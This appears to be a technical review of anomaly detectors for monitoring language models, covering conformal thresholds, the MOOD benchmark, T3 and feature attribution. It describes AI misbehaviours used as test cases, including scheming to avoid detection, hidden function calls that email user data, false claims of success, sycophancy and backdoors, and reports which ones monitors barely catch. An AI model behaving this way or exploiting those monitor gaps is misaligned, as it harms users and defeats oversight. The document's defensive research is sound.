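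A legitimate skill can also trigger an alarm. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined popular instruction-tuned models, the largest changes included directions associated with solving equations, devising marketing strategies and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. If no one asks for a marketing strategy while the detector is learning its ranges, the first such request could trigger an alarm. Developers can't tell whether a behaviour is unwanted just from knowing that fine-tuning introduced it.

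The method can't identify a failure as new if the base model already had it. Zhong and Raghunathan tried analysing the weights without a base model, but detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others. In an accompanying post, *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, they describe the approach as coarse-grained. It assumes that singular vectors are the right units of analysis and can't separate behaviours that share a direction.

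Planted backdoors may also make the task easier than it would be in practice. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. They warn that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader fine-tuning. The warning matters most for *Watch the Weights*, because a small, specialised round of training makes fewer other changes that could hide a backdoor. It may also apply to the quirky models and to Keenan and colleagues' language backdoors, which researchers also created by fine-tuning on narrow tasks.

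## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

Anomaly scores have no natural scale. A squared Mahalanobis distance of 4,500 may be ordinary for one model's activations and extreme for another's, so developers set the threshold from the scores of approved cases.

### A threshold from held-out cases

Developers must set the threshold using cases they did not use to fit the detector, because a fitted model matches its own examples more closely than new ones. Suppose approved activations follow a Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions, and developers estimate its mean and covariance from 40,960 examples. The squared distances of those examples average 4,096, and about 1% of them exceed 4,296. But the squared distances of new approved cases average about 4,551, so a threshold of 4,296 would flag about 99% of new approved cases instead of 1%.

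Developers can avoid this by setting aside a calibration set of *n* approved cases. They fit the detector to the other cases, freeze it and score the calibration set. For a target false-positive rate α, they then flag any new case that scores above the *k*-th highest calibration score, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, *k* is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. With fewer than 99 cases, *k* is zero, and no score is high enough to justify an alarm at 1%.

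### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study an equivalent rule that gives each new case a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration cases scoring at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration cases score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The detector flags a case when its p-value is at most α. For an approved case, this rule guarantees that

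P(p(x) ≤ α) ≤ α

The proof only requires ranking the new case with the 999 calibration cases. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. Ties can only make false alarms rarer.

The guarantee holds however the detector computes its scores. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), for example, scores an input by how much dropout (random switching-off of neurons) a specialised language model tolerates while processing it. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that assigned scores at random would also satisfy it while catching 1% of the bad cases.

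The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. In practice, the assumption can fail in several ways:

- Users change what they ask for. If the approved cases in deployment differ from the calibration cases by a total variation distance of ε (the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event), the false-positive rate can reach α + ε. This can be far above the target: one of Feng and colleagues' monitors, set to 1% on familiar conversations, flagged 98.4% of harmless ones in Swahili.
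- Approval introduces a bias. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, point out that confirmed-legitimate cases are those that a system cleared automatically, an analyst reviewed or a customer confirmed, and none of these groups is a random sample.
- Developers update the model or the detector. The old calibration scores then no longer apply, and developers have to score a fresh set.
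- Cases depend on one another. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which applies conformal detection to language-model agents, states the false-alarm bound for independent samples from one distribution. Successive steps in an agent's session are not independent, so it is safer to calibrate on whole sessions.

Developers who run several detectors at once also need to correct for the combined false positives, since five detectors with a 1% false-positive rate each could together flag up to 5% of approved cases. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) converts several scores into conformal p-values and compares them with a ranked series of thresholds, which keeps the combined false-positive rate under a chosen limit.

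### One calibration set

Even when the cases are exchangeable, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn, and they have only one. With continuous scores, the real false-positive rate for a given set follows a beta distribution:

false-positive rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

With 999 calibration cases and a 1% target, the real rate has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 7% of calibration sets would give a rate above 1.5%. With 9,999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 points. The relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), so a stricter target needs a larger calibration set for the same relative precision.

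Bates and colleagues also derive adjusted p-values for developers who want assurance about their own calibration set. With 1,000 cases and 90% confidence, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The detector then flags fewer cases and so catches fewer bad ones.

### Scores with few distinct values

Bista and colleagues tested conformal thresholds on a collection of 39,935 emails. They scored the emails with a classifier trained on labelled phishing and spam, and with two language models prompted for the probability of phishing. None of these models was a one-class detector, but the researchers set the thresholds as they would for one, using 2,000 legitimate emails alone.

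One of the language models, Claude Sonnet 4, used only eleven different scores. Bista and colleagues tuned a threshold to flag 1% of legitimate emails in a validation set, but the same threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails in the test set. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o used ten different scores, and the conformal threshold reduced its recall from 88.7% to 56.4%. The threshold had to exclude a block of emails with the same score, which left a false-positive rate of 0.1%, well below the target.

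Averaging three sampled answers from GPT-4o produced 105 distinct scores and a recall of 73.2%, with 0.5% of legitimate emails flagged. The trained classifier produced 1,176 distinct scores, and its tuned and conformal thresholds gave similar results. Developers should therefore check how many distinct scores a detector produces before choosing a strict threshold.

### When bad cases are rare

A false-positive rate of 1% applies to every approved case, so false alarms can far outnumber correct detections when bad cases are rare. If a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are bad, a detector with 45% recall would catch about 45 of the bad conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000 approved ones.

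| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Approved | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,044 | 989,956 | 1,000,000 |

Only 45 of the 10,044 alarms are real, or about one in 223. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, checking all of them takes 837 hours. The detector also misses 55 bad conversations.

The alarms are still useful. A reviewer who picked conversations at random would find one bad case in 10,000, so the detector makes the search about 45 times more efficient. This factor is roughly recall divided by the false-positive rate when bad cases and alarms are both rare. Whether it is enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Running a second automated check may take little compute, while blocking 9,999 harmless conversations could make the service unpleasant to use.

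For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise at most 45 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.0045%. The smallest conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so developers would need about 22,000 calibration cases before any score could pass such a threshold. They would need many more to estimate the threshold accurately, and recall would probably fall well below 45%.

Developers can also control the share of false alarms directly with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They sort the p-values of *m* new cases from lowest to highest, find the largest *i* for which

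p_(i) ≤ iq / m

and flag the first *i* cases. The expected share of false alarms among those flagged is then at most *q*. Bates and colleagues proved that this works for conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set. The result is again an average over calibration sets.

Other standard procedures fail because of that dependence. Fisher's combination test, for example, adds up the logarithms of many p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomaly. When there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm for about 20.5% of clean batches. Bates and colleagues give a corrected version.

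### Recall at the threshold in use

AUROC averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and most of those rates are too high for a monitor to use. Rates below 5% make up only a twentieth of the range, so a detector could catch nothing at a 5% false-positive rate and still reach an AUROC of 0.95 if it caught everything at higher rates.

This is how Chen and colleagues' best detector on Llama 3 8B, with its AUROC of 0.937, could catch only 45.7% of unsafe cases at a 5% false-positive rate. On Ministral 8B, the same method had a lower AUROC, 0.914, but caught 67.5%. Comparing methods on one model can be just as misleading:

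| Model | Method | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | FREQMASK-KM | 0.914 | 67.5% |
| Ministral 8B | One-class SVM | 0.829 | 69.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | FREQMASK-KM | 0.856 | 26.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Gaussian mixture | 0.861 | 62.4% |

On Ministral, the method with the much lower AUROC has slightly higher recall. On Gemma, two methods have nearly identical AUROCs, but their recall differs by 36 percentage points. In the example of a million conversations, even a 5% false-positive rate would produce 49,995 false alarms, so developers would also want to see recall at far lower false-positive rates.

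### Why MOOD restricts its training data

Feng and colleagues could not use existing guard models for the MOOD benchmark because developers have trained them on huge collections of safety data. To use these models, the researchers would first have had to discover several new types of failure, and developers would probably train the next generation of guard models on those failures.

They instead trained their own monitors on deliberately narrow data. For the labelled conversations, they took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset released by Anthropic, and had a language model reply with varying levels of harmful intent. A second model judged how harmful each reply was. They then tested the monitors on seven types of failure that they had kept out of this training data:

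- jailbreaks;
- deception about missing or failed functions, as in the playlist case;
- hidden function calls, such as emailing a user's data to someone while answering a question about prime numbers;
- computer code with security flaws;
- scheming, where the assistant's visible reasoning includes a plan to harm the user and avoid detection;
- extreme sycophancy;
- controlling replies, which subtly steer users towards actions that harm them.

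Such behaviour may have appeared in the original training data of the underlying language models. Feng and colleagues argue that the restriction still gives a fair test, because a guard model learns which behaviour counts as unsafe from its later training.

Feng and colleagues also had a language model check the datasets for leaks. It found the defining property of each failure in at least 92.8% of the corresponding test conversations, and usually in under 2% of the guard models' training conversations. The exceptions were jailbreaks, at 2.9%, and controlling replies, at 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checking model. If some are real, the high recall on controlling replies is partly due to the guard models having seen such replies in training.

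### Four kinds of detector

MOOD compares four ways of recognising unfamiliar conversations:

1. An ensemble of five guard models, which takes the highest of their scores. If the models disagree about an unfamiliar case, at least one of them may flag it.
2. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the tokens of a new one.
3. Mahalanobis distance, computed on the guard model's activations at the last layer and last token.
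4. An instruction-tuned model, which receives a set of written principles and rates how well a conversation follows them, or how certain it is of its judgement.

To combine a guard model with a detector, Feng and colleagues add the scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_detector(x)

They choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, without using the seven unforeseen types. The table gives the recall of monitors built on Google's Gemma 2 9B at a false-positive rate of exactly 1%.

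| Failure type | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about functions | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
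| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rises from 39% to 45%. These averages match the table only if they include an eighth test set, of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, on which the guard model alone already catches 90.8%. For the seven unforeseen types, average recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the gain is slightly larger than the published one, but recall is lower both before and after.

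Detection rates also vary widely around the average. The combined monitor catches at least half of the conversations in four failure types and almost none in the other three. It flags insecure code 0.6% of the time, less often than it flags familiar safe conversations.

Perplexity partly explains this. Most tokens in a sycophantic reply are unusual, but a false claim about a function adds only a few unusual tokens, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes their effect. Adding perplexity to Mahalanobis distance therefore makes sycophancy easier to detect but both kinds of function deception harder.

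The other two kinds of detector did worse. The ensemble had a published average of 37.1%, below that of a single guard model, because its five members gave highly correlated scores. The instruction-tuned model averaged 18.2% when it rated conversations against the principles, and its ratings caught nothing on five of the six underlying models. The likely cause is the problem Bista and colleagues found with coarse scores. If more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible rating, any threshold that flags anything will exceed the 1% limit.

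### How much detection adds

Adding both detectors raises the published average less at the strict thresholds that rare failures require. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the average rises from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, it rises from 44.1% to 50.2%, and Mahalanobis distance alone reaches 56.3%.

Mahalanobis distance also depends on labelled failures here, because the activations come from a guard model trained on them. When Feng and colleagues used activations from the original Gemma model instead, average recall on the seven types was between 32.0% and 32.7%, barely above the 31.3% of the guard model alone. Training on known failures apparently changed the activations in ways that helped detect some unknown ones. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work with only approved examples.

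The paper's best-known result compares a small monitor with a large one, both using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors had a published average of 36.7%, against 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard model with no detector. The small monitor's advantage came mainly from scheming, where it caught 43.3% and the large one caught 24.8%. The large monitor caught more controlling replies (86.3% against 74.2%) and more familiar failures (88.6% against 84.2%).

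The result did not hold for Gemma. The smallest Gemma model with both detectors averaged 34.8%, while the largest Gemma guard model, only about 13 times larger, averaged 40.4% alone. Adding a detector may take less compute than using a larger guard model, but one family of models is not enough to establish a general rule.

Another alternative is to train on more labelled data. For each failure type, Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on the original data plus the other six types. Average recall on the type left out was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the detectors. Recall on scheming rose to 81.6%, but recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%.

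Some of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve deception with functions. But developers who know of several kinds of failure should probably train on them before relying on a detector to catch other kinds.

### Trust The Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, make a much stronger claim for learning from safe examples alone. Their method, T3, uses text rather than a model's activations, so customers without access to a model's internals can use it too. Its reference set contains about 40,000 harmless texts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three collections of instructions and conversations.

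Three embedding models each turn a text into a vector that represents its meaning. For each vector, T3 computes four statistics from balls that reach to a point's *k* nearest neighbours:

- precision is 1 if the new text falls inside the ball around any reference text, and 0 otherwise;
- density counts how many of those balls contain the new text, divided by *k* times the number of reference texts;
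- recall (a different quantity from the recall of a detector) is the share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball;
- coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

This gives twelve numbers per text. A Gaussian mixture or one-class SVM fitted to the numbers for safe texts produces the anomaly score.

The last two statistics depend on which other texts T3 is testing, because the radius of the new text's ball is the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the test batch. Suppose reference texts lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, *k* is 1, and a new text lies at 9. If the only other text in the batch lies at 9.2, the ball has a radius of 0.2 and contains no reference text, so coverage is 0. If the other text lies at 1.4, the radius is 7.6 and the ball contains the reference text at 2, so coverage is 1. A batch of similar harmful texts could look more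 anomalous than the same texts scattered through ordinary traffic.

Ganguly and colleagues report the best results to date across 18 benchmarks, with up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, the SVM version reaches an AUROC of 0.994. They also report AUROCs above 0.995 for policy violations in computer code and human resources. In their tests, a detector fitted only to English scores consistently high in more than 14 languages.

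Ganguly and colleagues measure false positives as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. T3 scores 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on a hate-speech collection by Davidson and co-authors. Ganguly and colleagues give 75.2% and 61.7% for the best competing method, but their own results list Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, at 51.7% and 10.7%. Using Perspective API as the comparison reduces T3's improvement on the Davidson collection from a factor of about 18 to a factor of about three.

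Developers without harmful examples also can't find the threshold that catches 95% of them, so they can't use these figures to predict how a detector will perform in use. Results on attacks were more mixed. T3's two versions scored about 16% and 17% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, but between 45% and 67% on HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

A more serious problem is that, in the main benchmarks, the safe test texts come from the same three collections as the reference set, while the harmful texts come from other datasets, several of them made up of social media posts or comments. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by length, punctuation or subject. A detector that gave every social media post a score of 1 and every instruction a score of 0 would reach an AUROC of 1 on a benchmark of hateful posts, but it would also flag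 a harmless post about the weather.

Bista and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only word frequencies could identify, with 97.7% accuracy, which dataset an email in their collection came from. This doesn't undermine their comparison of thresholds, because they applied every threshold to the same scores. It would have mattered a great deal if they had claimed that a one-class detector recognised phishing.

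This could explain some of T3's most impressive results. Harmful Japanese text differs from an English reference set in language as well as content, and code that violates a policy also differs from general instructions because it is code. A high AUROC doesn't show that the detector responded to harm unless harmless Japanese text and harmless code score low.

Nine older anomaly detectors, using one of the same embedding models, often did little better than chance on these benchmarks, so not every method can easily tell the datasets apart. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, although a better detector would also be better at recognising datasets.

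Ganguly and colleagues ran one test in which the safe and harmful texts came from the same dataset, HH-RLHF. It contains pairs of replies, one of which a human rater preferred. They treated the preferred replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method scored an AUROC of about 0.5. They blame the data, because many of the "safe" replies contain toxic language and the two replies in a pair are often almost identical. This is reasonable, since a rejected reply may also be harmless. The test therefore doesn't prove that T3 detects only which dataset a text came from, but it provides no evidence that T3 detects harm.

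Their over-refusal test is a better reply. It uses OR-Bench, which measures how often a safety system rejects harmless prompts that look dangerous. A detector that treated every unfamiliar dataset as harmful should do badly on it. T3 reached AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.934, and its two versions had reported false-positive rates of 22.2% and 25.2%. The rates for two specialised guard models were higher, at 43.5% for DuoGuard and 53.2% for PolyGuard, but a version of Meta's Llama Guard had a lower rate of 14.8%.

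This suggests that T3 responds to more than alarming words or an unfamiliar source. But OR-Bench covers requests to an assistant, as does most of the reference set. It doesn't test harmless social media posts, code or Japanese. T3 also did poorly on XSTest, another over-refusal benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.679 and 0.580.

The problem affects other studies to different degrees. Chen and colleagues included the safe parts of their safety benchmarks among the safe cases, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising a benchmark. But when they added harmless texts from two datasets the detector had not seen, FREQMASK-KM's AUROC on Llama 3 fell to 0.712. In MOOD, the prompts for scheming, sycophancy and controlling replies come from the same source as the training prompts, so only the replies differ. The function tests lack this control because MOOD contains no set of honest replies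 to failed calls.

### Controls for a fairer test

A tester can separate the two explanations by changing the source and the harmfulness of the texts independently:

- Take harmless and harmful texts from the same dataset, and compute AUROC within each dataset. A detector that recognises only the source will score about 0.5.
- Build matched pairs that differ only in the behaviour of interest. For the playlist case, this means the same failed function call followed by an honest report in one version and a false claim of success in the other.
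- Leave one harmless collection out of the reference set. For T3, a tester could fit the detector to Alpaca and Dolly, then measure how much of OpenAssistant it flags at a threshold set on the first two.
- Train a simple classifier on word frequencies or text length to predict the source. If it separates the test groups as well as the detector does, the benchmark can't show that the detector measures anything deeper. Feng and colleagues made a related check and found that the lengths and reading levels of MOOD's test conversations overlapped considerably with those of the training data.
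- Where a score depends on the batch, mix harmful and harmless texts in realistic proportions, or score each text alone.
- Fix the threshold on approved cases before scoring any bad ones. Then report recall for each type of failure separately, at several false-positive rates, including rates well below 1%.

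## Tracing an alarm to internal features

After an alarm, developers can ask which features raised the anomaly score or which features produced the behaviour, and these can be different features. In the playlist case, a feature for error messages might account for most of the score, while other features led the assistant to claim success. Dividing the score among the features shows which ones raised it, but not which ones produced the behaviour.

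### Scores that are already sums

The division is easiest when the score is a sum over features, as it is in FREQMASK-KM, the simpler detector by Chen and colleagues. It adds up the absolute differences between a case and the nearest cluster centre. Suppose there are four features and the detector keeps all of them:

| Feature | Centre | Flagged case | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
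| B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 4.2 |

Feature B accounts for 71% of the score. Setting it back to 0 would lower the score to 1.2, provided the nearest centre stayed the same. Developers should also record the direction of each difference, because the absolute value doesn't show it. B is normally inactive but is active here, while C is weaker than usual.

A feature can have a large share without being unusual. If C often differs from its centre by 1 in approved cases, while D almost never differs by more than 0.01, D is the more unusual of the two despite its small share. Developers can check this by comparing each feature's share with its shares in approved cases from the same cluster.

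The comparison has to be within the cluster because scores vary a lot between clusters. For Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues looked at the 98 clusters that contained at least ten safe cases, using the threshold that flagged 5% of safe cases overall. In 71 of these clusters, no safe case scored above the threshold. In seven others, more than half of the safe cases scored above it, so a trace from one of these seven may show only the cluster's ordinary variation.

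### Features the detector ignores

FREQMASK-KM keeps only the features most often active in safe data, which is 25 out of 16,384 on Gemma 4 26B. Suppose features A and C are common in safe data, and B and D are rare. The detector drops B and D, so the score falls from 4.2 to 1, and all of the remaining score comes from C.

If B is active only when the model misbehaves, the trace now points to C, a disturbed normal feature, and omits B, the new one. Developers would investigate why C was weak and might never look at B.

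They can avoid this by inspecting the excluded features after every alarm. The detector needs to ignore rare features when it scores thousands of cases, but a person examining one case doesn't. With roughly 100 features active on a typical input, the whole list is short enough to read. To rank it, developers can borrow the rarity weights from the energy score by Suresh and colleagues, multiplying each feature's strength by log((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of approved cases in which it was active. If B was active in one approved case in 10,000 and D in one in 100, the results are

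B: 3 × 9.21 = 27.6

D: 0.2 × 4.60 = 0.92

so B heads the list. A feature that was never active in the reference set would get an infinite weight, so developers have to set a minimum for p.

Rare features also turn up in harmless cases. If 10,000 features were each active in one approved case in 10,000, an approved case would have one of them active on average. Developers should therefore produce the same kind of list for some approved cases, to see how long and how strange these lists normally are.

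The SAE's dictionary may also lack a feature for the misbehaviour, in which case there is no feature B to find. Any evidence of the misbehaviour is then in the SAE's reconstruction error.

LEARNEDMASK-LORA, the other detector by Chen and colleagues, has less trouble with excluded features because its score is a reconstruction error. When its mask drops an active feature, that feature's contribution to the activation stays in the error and raises the score. Developers can't tell from the score alone which feature raised it, but they can add dropped features back one at a time and see how far the error falls. If the error is the vector (3, 1) and a dropped feature contributes (3, 0), restoring it reduces the squared error from 10 to 1. These reductions don't generally add up to the total error, since several features may contribute along similar directions.

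### Correlated features

Mahalanobis distance also divides exactly, but the result is harder to interpret. Take the two features from the earlier example, with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The point (3, 0) has a squared distance of 25. The squared distance is a sum with one term per feature:

d²(a) = Σ_k (a_k − μ_k) × [Σ⁻¹(a − μ)]_k

The term in square brackets is half the rate at which the squared distance changes with feature *k* (half the gradient). At (3, 0), this term is 8.33 for the first feature and −6.67 for the second, so their shares are 3 × 8.33 = 25 and 0 × (−6.67) = 0. Under this rule, the whole anomaly comes from the first feature.

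Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, proved that these shares are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The rule starts with every feature at its mean and switches them to their actual values one at a time. Each feature's share is the change it causes, averaged over all possible orders. The division is the only one with three properties:

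- the shares add up to the squared distance;
- two features that always cause the same change get equal shares;
- if a different mean and covariance make a feature's contribution at least as large in every combination, its share doesn't fall.

The number of calculations needed for Shapley values normally doubles with each extra feature, but the formula above gives them with very little computation. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) restates the result in work on data in which each observation is a table of numbers.

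The second feature is assigned no share of the alarm because its value, 0, is already its mean. But in approved cases where the first feature is 3, the second averages 2.4, so its value of 0 contributes to the alarm. Changing it to 2.4 reduces the squared distance from 25 to 9.

The Shapley rule measures how much each feature adds to the score by departing from its own average. Moving a feature to the value expected from the other features measures how much the score would fall if that feature agreed with them. In this example, moving the first feature to 0, the value expected from the second, would remove the whole score of 25. The reductions for the two features total 41, more than the score itself, because either change repairs the same mismatch.

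The difference matters when an expected feature is missing. Suppose the first feature represents a failed function call, the second represents admitting a problem, and the reference set contains many honest reports of failures. At (3, 0), a call has failed and the assistant hasn't admitted it. The Shapley shares attribute the alarm to the failed call and give the missing admission zero.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser considered setting each missing feature to the value expected from the others, which would give shares of 17 and 8 here. They preferred the simple mean because the alternative requires assumptions about the distribution and can be very slow with many features. Setting the missing features to their means is equivalent to scoring the remaining features on their own when the features are uncorrelated, but not in this example, contrary to what they state. With the second feature at its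 mean, the squared distance is 25, while scoring the first feature alone, with a value of 3 and a variance of 1, gives 9.

Shares can also be negative. At (3, 1), the squared distance is 14.4 and the shares are 18.3 and −3.9. This case is less anomalous than (3, 0) because the second feature is slightly higher, as it should be when the first is high. The second feature is still too low, though, and raising it to 2.4 would reduce the squared distance to 9.

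To detect unusual combinations, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser divide the score further into parts for single features and parts for pairs. At (2, −2), where the squared distance is 40, each feature's share was 20. The further division gives 2.2 to each feature alone and 35.6 to the pair, so most of the anomaly comes from the combination. This could help with the flattering answer about spark plugs, where car parts and praise may each be ordinary on their own. It doesn't help at (3, 0), where one feature is at its mean, because the pair's part is proportional to the product of the two features' deviations from their means and is therefore zero.

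Developers usually compute Mahalanobis distance on dense activations, whose entries seldom have names. They can still divide the score among SAE features, because the decoder is linear. If d_j is the direction that feature *j* adds to the activation, and z̄_j is the feature's average over the reference set, its share is

(z_j − z̄_j) × d_jᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct also gets a share, calculated in the same way, and the shares again add up to exactly d². If that part has the largest share, naming the features won't explain the alarm.

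### Gradients and baselines

The scores of Gaussian mixtures and one-class SVMs are not sums over features, so developers have to approximate. The quickest method is gradient times activation. It works like attribution patching, but uses the slope of the anomaly score instead of the slope of the model's answer:

share_j = (z_j − z̄_j) × ∂S/∂z_j

One backward pass through the detector gives the slope of the score with respect to every feature. But the slope at the flagged case may differ from the slopes between the average and that case. For example, if the score is z² and the average is z = 0, a case at z = 3 scores 9. The slope there is 6, so the method assigns the feature 6 × 3 = 18, twice the actual score.

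*Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) describes a worse failure, in which the feature that makes a case anomalous gets no share of the score. Suppose approved cases cluster around 0 and 10 on one feature. A case at 5 is midway between the clusters, so the score has a local peak there and its slope is zero. Any method that relies on the slope at that point therefore attributes none of the score to the feature.

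Integrated gradients avoids both problems by choosing a baseline, z̃, and averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the flagged case:

share_j = (z_j − z̃_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂z_j (z̃ + t(z − z̃)) dt

The shares add up to S(z) − S(z̃), the difference between the two scores. In the example with z², the average slope between 0 and 3 is 3, so the share is 3 × 3 = 9. Software approximates the integral by averaging the slope at a limited number of points.

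The choice of baseline can change which feature an alarm is attributed to. For the point (3, 0) and Mahalanobis distance, using the mean as the baseline gives the two features shares of 25 and 0, the same as the Shapley shares. Using (3, 2.4) as the baseline gives 0 and 16. The first pair explains why the case differs from the average approved case, and the second explains why it differs from a typical approved case with the same value of the first feature.

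To explain why a case looks abnormal, the cluster centre is a better baseline than setting every SAE feature to zero, because approved cases have active features. In the table of four features, the zero baseline itself has a score of 2.5. Feature C's share would be −1 with that baseline, because moving from 0 to 1 brings it closer to its normal value of 2, whereas its share is 1 with the cluster centre. An actual approved example near the flagged case may be a better baseline still. The overall average is riskier because it may fall in a gap between clusters.

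### One-class support vector machines

Kauffmann and colleagues developed a method for one-class SVMs that passes the score backwards through the detector's own calculation. Such a detector compares a case x with its support vectors u_j:

g(x) = Σ_j α_j exp(−γ‖x − u_j‖²)

The weights α_j come from fitting. A low g means that the case resembles none of the support vectors, but g flattens out near zero for distant cases, so it distinguishes poorly between far and very far. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore score a case by −log g(x), which keeps growing with distance. They then divide the score in four steps:

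1. For each support vector, calculate h_j = γ‖x − u_j‖² − log α_j, an adjusted distance.
2. Combine these into the score, −log Σ_j exp(−h_j). The smallest distances dominate, so the score is high only if the case is far from every support vector.
3. Divide the score among the support vectors in proportion to exp(−h_j), which gives the nearest ones the most.
4. Divide each support vector's part among the features in proportion to their squared differences from it.

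If the case is at (3, 1) and the only support vector close to it is at (0, 0), the squared differences are 9 and 1, so the first feature gets 90% of the part of the score that the method distributes. Some of the score may come from the weights α_j rather than from distance, and the method does not assign that part to any feature.

Comparing a case with only its nearest support vector would be simpler, but a tiny change in the case could then change which support vector is nearest, and with it the explanation. FREQMASK-KM has this weakness because it measures from the nearest centre. When two centres are almost equally close, developers should compute the shares for both.

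Kauffmann and colleagues tested the method on images where they knew which parts were anomalous. Each normal image had a handwritten digit of one class on the left and a blank panel on the right. They made two kinds of anomaly, one with an extra digit on the right and one with wrong digits on both sides. The method located both kinds correctly. A Gaussian model that treated each pixel separately located the extra digit, but largely missed the left side when both sides were wrong.

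A likely reason is that the right panel was blank in every training image, so its pixels hardly varied and any mark there carried a very large weight. Features that barely vary in the reference set can likewise dominate Mahalanobis shares computed on activations. This is less clearly a fault for activations than for pictures, because all pixels use the same brightness scale, while SAE features have no common unit.

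Another of their tests removed pixels in order of their shares and measured how quickly the anomaly score fell. Blanking a pixel could make an image more unusual, so they instead set the differences between that pixel and all the support vectors to zero. On small colour photographs, their ranking lowered the score faster than rankings based on gradients, the nearest support vector or the average pixel. This shows that the shares reflect what the detector responds to, though that may still be something irrelevant.

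Kauffmann and colleagues fitted a one-class SVM to messages that annotators had judged free of personal attacks, recording only which words each message contained. One flagged message began "Fantastic! Another idiot who can't spell." The word "fantastic" received the largest share of the anomaly score, ahead of "idiot", because it is rare in neutral messages, not because of the sarcasm. The method also gave shares to common words that the message lacked, such as "the" and "to". An SAE feature with a large share may likewise just be rare, so a plausible explanation of how it contributed to the failure is not evidence that it did.

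### Neurons outside their normal range

RangeAD, by Hinkamp and colleagues, uses the number of neurons outside their normal ranges as its score, so an alarm can be traced to those neurons without approximation. The trace is a list of neurons, which developers can group by layer, but it doesn't show how far outside its range each neuron was.

The list of out-of-range neurons can also be long. In one set of image tests, Hinkamp and colleagues recorded 17,664 neurons and set each neuron's range between the 1st and 99th percentiles. An average approved image would put about 2% of the neurons, or 353, outside their ranges. The researchers suggest raising an alarm when, for example, 10% are out of range, which here would be 1,766. Developers would have to remove the neurons that are often out of range in approved cases and then find a pattern in the rest.

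Hinkamp and colleagues tested only how well the count detects anomalies, using classifiers for tables, images and sounds. In the sound test, where gunshots were the anomaly among ordinary city noises, the count's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, compared with 0.80 for the best competing method. They didn't test whether the listed neurons explain an anomaly, and they left language models to future work.

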